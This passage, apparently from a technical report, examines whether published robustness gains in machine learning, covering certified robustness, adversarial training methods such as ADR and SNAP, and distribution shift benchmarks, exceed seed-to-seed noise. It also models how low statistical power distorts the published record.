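| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 | 98% |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 | 91% |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 | 59% |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 | 47% |
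| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 | 63% |
| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 | 73% |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 | 85% |

Almost all the variation on MNIST reflects real differences between networks. On the Mars images, up to half of it is specific to the 100 test images, and a larger test set would shrink that part. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed stays lucky on MNIST but not reliably on Mars. This is plausible, but correlations over ten networks are imprecise. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation, 0.311, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

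They point out that choosing the network with the highest certified accuracy is therefore a poor way to deal with seed noise. They also cite work by Jordan on ordinary accuracy, which found a correlation of only 0.03 between seeds' results on two test sets.

To find out whether the eleven gains are real, someone would have to repeat one of the certified training methods with ten or more seeds. If the published scores came from single runs, the smallest gain is distinguishable from seed noise only if the standard deviation across seeds is below 0.74 points. The limit is 1.8 points for the median gain and 3.6 for the largest. The lowest standard deviation among the Mars results, 4.9 points, is above all three limits. It is still unknown whether networks trained with certified methods vary this much.

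### Adversarial training

Seed noise is far smaller for adversarially trained image classifiers. In the two studies with five runs, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.20 points for ADR and its baseline, and 0.16 for the method by Cho and colleagues, or 0.11 on the ten rarest classes. These models were trained on attacks like those in the test, and every run was scored on the same 10,000 test images. A new sample of images would add a sampling error of about 0.5 points to a single score near 50%.

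For ADR and its baseline, the pooled standard deviation is 0.18 points, so a gap between two single runs has to exceed 0.49 points to be significant. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. At the upper end of its 95% interval, 0.34 points, the gap would have to exceed 0.93 points.

Wu, Wang and Chen report gains from single runs on three datasets. Replacing the usual labels with ADR raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 to 1.92 points in six comparisons with two older methods, clearly more than 0.49. The gains are smaller when ADR is combined with two techniques that were already in wide use, AWP and averaging the model's weights over training.

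| Dataset | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Three of the six gains are below 0.49, and only one is above 0.93. These thresholds are a rough guide, because they come from the spread of one network on CIFAR-10 under a different attack. All six gains are positive. If ADR made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, all six would have the same sign by chance only one time in 32. That supports a small average gain, but not a gain in any particular comparison. Adding ADR to the same two techniques lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.66 points when the starting point was TRADES, an older method that trades some ordinary accuracy for robustness. The ADR paper attributes the lack of improvement to the soft targets that TRADES already uses.

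ADR's claimed new best result on CIFAR-100 also leads by a small margin. ADR with the larger network scored 31.60%, while the closest published method without extra data scored 31.30%. The two scores come from different groups' training code, and each appears to describe a single model.

Establishing such small gains takes a lot of compute. If the larger network's results vary as much as the smaller one's, detecting the 0.25-point gain on CIFAR-10 needs about nine runs of each method. At the training times that Wu, Wang and Chen report, those runs would take four weeks on one graphics processor. For the 0.11-point gain on TinyImageNet-200, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, the formula gives 41 runs of each method, which would take more than a year.

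Cho and colleagues also report one gain within seed noise and one well outside it. Under AutoAttack, their method leads AWP by 0.15 points on CIFAR-100. That is about one standard deviation of its score under the weaker attack, and far too little to tell two methods apart from one run each. On the ten rarest classes, it scores 17.9% against 12.4% for the best competing method, a gain of 5.5 points, or about 50 times the spread of their own runs. The method was mainly meant to help these classes, so the results support its central claim, but its lead in overall robustness could be seed noise.

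SNAP's headline gain is even larger. Patil and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the model classified it correctly under three kinds of attack, each with a different limit on how the image can be changed. Adding SNAP to TRADES raised this score from 19.7% to 41.2%, and no spread measured for adversarial training comes near that 21.5-point gain. But they also report that another version of SNAP scored 35.6%, against 33.3% for a rival that takes similar compute to train. They ran the attacks on only 1,000 images, so this lead is 23 images, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

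### Distribution shift

Accuracy can vary much more between seeds when the test data differ from the training data. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. On pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

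In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. A training recipe can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on unusual data, because nothing in training favours one of them over another. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. Scores on ordinary data are therefore a poor guide to how many runs a robustness study needs.

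The Camelyon17 task in WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, is to detect tumours in tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Ordinary training averaged 70.3% accuracy over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If a new method varied equally, comparing ten runs of each would give 80% power only for gains of about 8 points or more. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same power would take about 160 runs of each. With three runs of each, the observed gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant.

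Seed noise is smaller under some other distribution shifts. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of prediction tasks on tabular data such as health and financial records, found little variation between seeds.

Some gains under distribution shift have disappeared for reasons other than seed noise. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave many methods for generalising to new data sources the same tuning budget and model selection rules. None of them beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, and unequal tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. In 2021, however, a method that averages a model's weights during training beat the previous best average on five of these benchmarks by 1.6 points.

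### How low power distorts the published record

Even when every test is sound, a collection of published results can mislead if most studies have few runs and researchers mainly publish successes. Suppose researchers try 1,000 new methods. One in ten is better than its baseline by one standard deviation, and the others perform the same as their baselines. Everyone uses three runs of each method and Welch's t-test at the 0.05 level.

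Suppose 100 of 1,000 new methods are real improvements and the other 900 perform the same as the baseline. With a power of 0.115, as in the simulations by Colas and colleagues, about 12 of the 100 real improvements come out significant. The other 900 methods produce about 45 significant results by chance, so only about 12 of the 57 significant results, or one in five, are real. About half of the 45 false positives favour the baseline, and researchers rarely publish those. Among the significant results that favour the new method, about one in three is real.

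| Runs of each method | Real improvements detected, out of 100 | Share real, all significant results | Share real, only those favouring the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 27 | 37% | 54% |
| 10 | 55 | 55% | 71% |
| 20 | 86 | 66% | 79% |
| 30 | 97 | 68% | 81% |

The first figure would rise from 20% to 27% if we used the 3.5% false positive rate that de Winter measured for Welch's test with three runs.

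Papers that report one score per method and highlight the higher one use no statistical test. In the same example, a useless method beats its baseline in half of single runs, and a useful one in 76%. That produces about 76 real winners and 450 false ones, so only one winner in seven is real, which is hardly better than the one in ten expected from picking methods at random.

Gains that reach significance are also exaggerated, because with few runs only a lucky result is large enough to pass. In this example the true gain is one standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, significant gains average almost two standard deviations with three runs of each method, about 1.3 with ten and about 1.1 with twenty. A second group that repeats a three-run study exactly will usually find a smaller gain that isn't significant, even if the method works.

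These figures assume that real gains are about as large as the seed noise. ADR's gain over plain adversarial training is 13 times the noise, so three runs would almost always be enough to detect it. The distortion is greatest for gains of a few tenths of a point over a strong baseline in adversarial training, and for gains of a few points on a noisy benchmark such as Camelyon17.

### Counts without a field-wide rate

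There seems to be no estimate of the share of all published robustness gains that lie within seed noise, only counts for small sets of results. Le and Cao's set of eleven papers is the largest for certified robustness. All eleven gains are smaller than the highest spread Le and Cao measured, but the caption of their table describes the set as papers that give no confidence interval. If they selected papers on that basis, the set doesn't show how common it is in the field to omit intervals.

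The gains in adversarial training can be set against the spreads from the five-run studies.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Runs | Against seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR and plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 2.31 | 5 of each | Far larger |
| ADR added to weight averaging and AWP, six settings | 0.11 to 1.14 | 1 of each | Three of six too small to separate from it |
| Cho and colleagues' method and AWP, AutoAttack | 0.15 | 1 of each | Too small to separate from it |
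| Cho and colleagues' method and the best rival, rarest classes | 5.5 | 5 and 1 | Far larger |
| SNAP with TRADES and TRADES alone, three kinds of attack | 21.5 | 1 of each | Far larger |
| SNAP and a rival of similar training cost, three kinds of attack | 2.3 | 1 of each | Unclear with 1,000 images |

Researchers who publish repeated runs are probably more careful than average, so these results can't represent the rest of the literature. An audit could estimate the true rate by drawing papers at random from a conference, retraining both methods in each paper with ten new seeds, and counting how many gains exceed seed noise. For a comparison like ADR's with the smaller network, training would take about 91 hours on one graphics processor. A hundred such comparisons would occupy ten processors for about five and a half weeks, not counting the time to run the attacks.
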